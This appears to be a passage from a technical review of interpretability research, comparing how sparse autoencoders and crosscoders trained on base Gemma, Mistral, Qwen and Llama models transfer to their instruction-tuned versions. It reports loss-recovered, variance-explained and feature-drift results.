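| Shared features | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features were artifacts of the L1 penalty, which causes two errors. In "complete shrinkage", a feature is weaker in the base model but still present, and the penalty shrinks its base direction to zero. In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder splits a shared feature into a base-only copy and a chat-only copy. The L1 penalty on each feature is $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$, so the two copies have the same total penalty as the single shared feature. BatchTopK discourages the split because it limits the number of active features, and the two copies count as two.

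To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues tested how well each chat-only feature could explain the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error. A feature that really is specific to the chat model should explain little of either. Most BatchTopK chat-only features passed this test, and most L1 ones failed. The same pattern appeared in two Llama 3 models.

The BatchTopK chat-only features were also easy to interpret. They included features for false statements by the user, requests for a summary and several grounds for refusal. When the researchers strengthened a feature for harmful requests and asked the chat model about making cheese, it began its answer by refusing to give instructions.

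In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of shared features had base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. So a feature can survive instruction tuning and still change direction noticeably, a possibility Kutsyk could not test with a single SAE. These figures are for Gemma 2, and the features of first-generation Gemma may have changed differently. The figures also describe general instruction tuning, while *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a modified method for narrower fine-tunes.

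Crosscoders still can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different text, because each feature has a single activation strength for both models. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in nearly the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. The chat model seems to keep those directions but use them on different text, which is close to what Galichin and colleagues call feature drift.

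## Comparison with SAEs trained on instruction-tuned models

Kutsyk and colleagues compared the base SAE's score on each fine-tune with its score on the base model. That comparison can't show whether any SAE would have scored better on the fine-tune. The Python model's activations might be hard to write as a sum of a few features, and then an SAE trained on them would have scored poorly too. Kissane and colleagues had already trained an SAE on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, but not on the Python model fine-tuned from it.

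### Loss recovered

Kissane and colleagues studied three model families. In each, they trained one SAE on a middle layer of the base model and a second on the same layer of the instruction-tuned model. Both SAEs learned from the Pile, a large public collection of general text. Their main score was loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

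Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's loss with its true activations, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the SAE's reconstructions, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the residual stream activations at that layer. A score of 100% means that using the reconstructions does not increase the loss. A score of 0% means that they are no better than zeros, and a negative score means that they are worse.

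For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, the clean loss was 3.13 and the ablated loss 12.45, a gap of 9.32. The base SAE gave a loss of 10.12, so it recovered (12.45 − 10.12) / 9.32, or 25% of the gap. The chat SAE gave a loss of 3.19 and recovered 99%. A sparse set of features can therefore describe the instruction-tuned model well. The base SAE fails because of a mismatch between the two models.

| Instruction-tuned model | SAE | L0 | Loss delta | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
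|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | chat | 60 | 0.06 | 99.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2B | base | 219 | 6.99 | 25.3% | −14.99 |
| Mistral-7B | chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.0% | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | base | 126 | 0.10 | 98.9% | 0.61 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | chat | 27 | 0.43 | 95.8% | 0.76 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base | 18 | 0.24 | 97.6% | 0.59 |

These figures exclude the outlier tokens. For Mistral, the two SAEs perform almost equally well. For Qwen, the base SAE preserves the predictions better than the chat SAE does, even though it explains less of the variance.

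Loss recovered is a lenient score because its baseline, wiping the whole residual stream, is so extreme. Kissane and colleagues call that baseline very unrealistic. For Mistral, one percentage point corresponds to about 0.09 of loss, so the seemingly negligible difference between 98.9% and 99.0% means that the base SAE does about a quarter more damage than the chat SAE.

Gemma SAEs transfer poorly in both directions, but the chat SAE does much worse on the base model than the base SAE does on the chat model. When Kissane and colleagues ran the chat SAE on the base model, an average of 6,928 of its 32,768 features activated on each token, and the loss rose from 2.11 to 98.3. The same swap for Mistral recovered 97% of the loss.

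The Gemma result was even worse on conversational text. Kissane and colleagues took about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and had each instruction-tuned model write the replies. On Gemma's replies, the base SAE scored −54% and the chat SAE 97%. On Mistral's replies, both scored between 97% and 98%. The 25% for Gemma is therefore a fairly favorable result, since it was measured on text unlike what the model is meant for. Results for the Python fine-tune may likewise be worse on actual Python requests than on general text.

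### The Python fine-tune on the same scale

Kutsyk and colleagues did not measure an ablated loss, but Kissane and colleagues' figure of 12.45 allows a rough estimate of the loss recovered. The Python fine-tune has a clean loss of 3.29 and a loss of 7.50 under reconstruction, so its loss recovered is (12.45 − 7.50) / (12.45 − 3.29), or about 54%.

This estimate combines results from different SAEs, text and layers (layer 6 in the post and layer 9 in Kissane and colleagues' work). The borrowed 12.45 is probably the safest part of the calculation because it equals the loss from guessing evenly among all of Gemma's tokens. Base and instruction-tuned Gemma both have this loss when their activations are zeroed, and a close descendant with the same vocabulary should too.

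Kutsyk and his coauthors expected the extra round of training on Python to make transfer even worse than Kissane and colleagues had found. Instead, the Python model's 54% is higher than the instruction-tuned model's 25%, and its variance explained of −10.27 is less bad than −14.99. Python training probably didn't help, though. The Python model was tested at layer 6, which has fewer altered layers upstream than layer 9, and this could account for the milder failure. The comparison does show that instruction tuning alone is enough to break the base SAE this badly.

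### Why first-generation Gemma might be different

Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of Gemma 2B's base and instruction-tuned versions. Tom Lieberum, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had found this difference by comparing the weights of base and instruction-tuned models. Kutsyk's team accepted the same explanation.

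The weight difference is a reasonable explanation, since models with very different weights usually have different activations, but it leaves open why instruction tuning changed this model so much more than the others. Gemma is also the only family in the comparison where transfer fails, so any other trait peculiar to Gemma would also separate it from Mistral and Qwen.

A commenter on Kutsyk's post, who had worked at Google, guessed that the cause was distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The commenter supposed that Google had made Gemma 2B this way, and that the two models Kutsyk compared might be separate students of similar but not identical teachers. Unrelated students would have activations with a cosine similarity near 0. The measured average was 0.669, so the commenter inferred that the students had started from similar small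 models, or at least from the same token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input).

Kutsyk replied that the Python model was just a full fine-tune of the instruction-tuned Gemma, probably with few training steps, and that base SAEs already failed on the instruction-tuned model. He expected the commenter's reasoning to apply to the base and instruction-tuned models too. So if separate distillation did happen, it would have to have been between Google's base and instruction-tuned models, before Shah's work.

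The commenter offered this as an informed guess, without a supporting document. The nearly unchanged unembedding matrix is consistent with the guess, but also with ordinary instruction tuning, since the models would share a starting point either way. Instruction-tuning the base Gemma 2B in the usual way and measuring how far its activations move could help test the guess. If they stay close to the originals even after long training, Google probably did something other than ordinary instruction tuning.

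### Training the base SAE a little further

Kutsyk and colleagues wrote that fairly little further training can restore SAEs that do not transfer by default, but the evidence they cite is narrower. Kissane and colleagues repaired base SAEs for Mistral and Qwen, and those SAEs already worked on everything except outlier tokens. They did not try the repair on Gemma.

The Mistral repair took 5 million activations instead of 800 million, but Kissane and colleagues also cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256, so the SAE still received about a tenth as many updates as full training would have given it. With outlier tokens included, the results were:

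| SAE on Mistral-7B Instruct | L0 | Loss delta | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Base SAE, trained further | 86 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Chat SAE from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Repairing the Qwen SAE took only 2.5 million activations and raised its variance explained from −1.60 to 0.74, close to the chat SAE's 0.76. Its loss delta ended slightly lower than the chat SAE's. So an SAE with a badly negative variance explained can still be repairable. But Qwen's negative value came from a small number of extreme tokens, whereas the base SAE for Gemma fails on ordinary text even with the extreme tokens removed. The Gemma SAE might need far more training, and at some point repairing it would amount to training a new one. Kissane and colleagues also didn't check whether the repaired SAEs' features were as interpretable as those of an SAE trained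 from scratch.

### Base SAEs on Gemma 2

Gemma 2 behaved much more like Mistral than the first Gemma did. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of the base Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For comparison, they trained chat SAEs at three depths of the instruction-tuned 9B model, on the same documents as the base SAEs but wrapped in Gemma's conversation format.

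Kutsyk's team tested the base SAEs and the chat SAEs on 1,024 replies that the instruction-tuned model had written. The base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did. They also did reasonably well on the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), but trailed the chat SAEs by more.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may arise because fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, while adding some new ones specific to conversation. If the new features matter little for predicting the next token, an SAE that lacks them will leave more variance unexplained without making the model's predictions much worse. The Qwen figures from Kissane and colleagues show the same pattern, and Minder and colleagues' better crosscoder had few chat-only features. The hypothesis still needs a direct test. A feature can matter a great deal for safety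 while barely affecting average loss, especially if it concerns rare requests.

There is less evidence for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, because Lieberum and colleagues trained no chat SAEs for it and report only that the base SAEs transferred well by FVU on users' prompts. For the 9B model, they also tried rescaling the chat model's activations to the average size of the base model's. This didn't help, so a simple change in vector length didn't cause whatever disadvantage the base SAEs had on Gemma 2.

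Galichin and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on six models, two each from Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the network. They first moved the base SAE from general text to conversations, which increased FVU by about 5%. They then switched from the base model to the instruction-tuned model, which added another 2–3%, for a total of 7–8%. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than chat SAEs.

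Most of the deterioration thus came from the text. The 2–3% corresponds to Kutsyk's question about changing the model while keeping the text fixed. The 9% gap may be an underestimate, because the base SAEs were trained on 2 billion tokens and the chat SAEs on only 0.5 billion.

The paper does not specify whether its percentages are percentage points or relative changes. Starting from an FVU of 0.20, an increase of 8 points gives 0.28, while a relative increase of 8% gives about 0.22. The reported steps add up to 7–8% under either reading. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the paper plots the FVU as bars without printing the values, on scales that end at 0.35 for early layers and 0.30 for the others. So even if the percentages are points, the base SAEs leave at most roughly a third of the variance unexplained. The corresponding FVU for the instruction-tuned first-generation Gemma is 16.

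Part of this large contrast may come from the design of the SAEs. Galichin and colleagues used TopK SAEs, which keep only the 100 strongest features on each token. The older SAEs for Gemma 2B have no such limit, so thousands of features can activate at once and their errors add up. A TopK SAE might have failed less badly on first-generation Gemma, but the design alone probably would not have made transfer succeed, since Kissane and colleagues got good transfer on Mistral and Qwen with the older kind of SAE.

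### Feature drift

Kissane and colleagues thought SAEs transferred because the two models' residual streams were very similar, but Galichin and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. They ran the same general text through each base model and its instruction-tuned version and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. If similarity fully explained the transfer, the base SAE should have done badly on these tokens.

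To check, they compared two ways of approximating the instruction-tuned model's activation $x'$. One is the base SAE's reconstruction, $S(x')$, and the other is simply the base model's activation $x$ at the same token. Their "explained ratio" divides one error by the other:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x', S(x'))}{\text{MSE}(x', x)}$$

MSE is mean squared error. A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to $x'$ than $x$ is, so the SAE must be capturing something that changed in fine-tuning. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

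They also measured the overlap in active features between the two models, dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. This ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, they would share between about 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when and how strongly existing features activate, which they call feature drift, and that a base SAE transfers because its directions remain useful. In a case study of Gemma 2 2B, they found that features from the base SAE help to control the instruction-tuned model's refusals of harmful requests.

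The argument has some gaps. A ratio below 1 is easier to reach on tokens chosen for their large differences, because choosing them this way makes the denominator large. Low overlap could also mean that the SAE represents these tokens poorly and activates somewhat arbitrary features. Galichin and colleagues reject this explanation because FVU rose only modestly, but they measured the rise over all tokens, most of which were similar in the two models. Reporting FVU and overlap separately for similar and dissimilar tokens would address both objections.

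The result also does not show that SAEs still work after a change as large as the one in first-generation Gemma. This test classes a token with a cosine similarity of 0.89 as dissimilar, while the average for Kutsyk's Gemma pair was 0.669. Still, if the argument is right, low similarity alone does not explain why the Gemma SAE failed. The activations must also have changed in ways that the SAE's existing directions, as selected by its encoder, represent poorly.

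### Failure in the last layer

Most of these experiments stop well before the end of the network, where transfer may be harder. *DLM-Scope* compares SAEs trained on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a masked-token model, at six layers. In layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two SAEs had nearly the same effect on the instruction-tuned model's loss. In layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE raised the loss clearly more. The pattern was the same when the model wrote replies to instructions.

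*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a base SAE also did poorly at the end of Qwen3-1.7B Instruct, explaining only 0.50 of the variance after block 27, the last block. Without the same SAE's score on the base model, it is hard to know how much of the shortfall comes from instruction tuning. An earlier check gave 0.82, but it used activations from after block 23, a position the SAE wasn't trained for, so the two figures don't measure the effect of depth.

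It would make sense for SAEs to transfer poorly in the last layers, because those layers turn the model's internal state into a choice of next token, and instruction tuning changes those choices directly. But this can't explain the results for first-generation Gemma, where both SAEs that failed were at or before the midpoint of an 18-layer model. The good results for Gemma 2 come from no deeper than about three-quarters of the way through the model, so they don't rule out failure in its final layers.

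### SAEs for both versions of Gemma 3

Researchers working on newer Gemma models no longer have to rely on a base SAE. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) provide SAEs for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, at five model sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They made the chat SAEs by training the base SAEs further, using real users' prompts and each Gemma model's own replies instead of general text. Kissane and colleagues had already tried training a base SAE further on Mistral.

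McDougall and colleagues say that starting each chat SAE from its base SAE speeds up training and makes the two directly comparable. Because each feature in the chat SAE begins as a particular feature in the base SAE, researchers can follow it from one to the other without having to match features, as they would with separately trained SAEs. However, the chat SAE may keep using the base model's features where an SAE trained from scratch would have found new ones, which could make fine-tuning look more like feature drift than it is.
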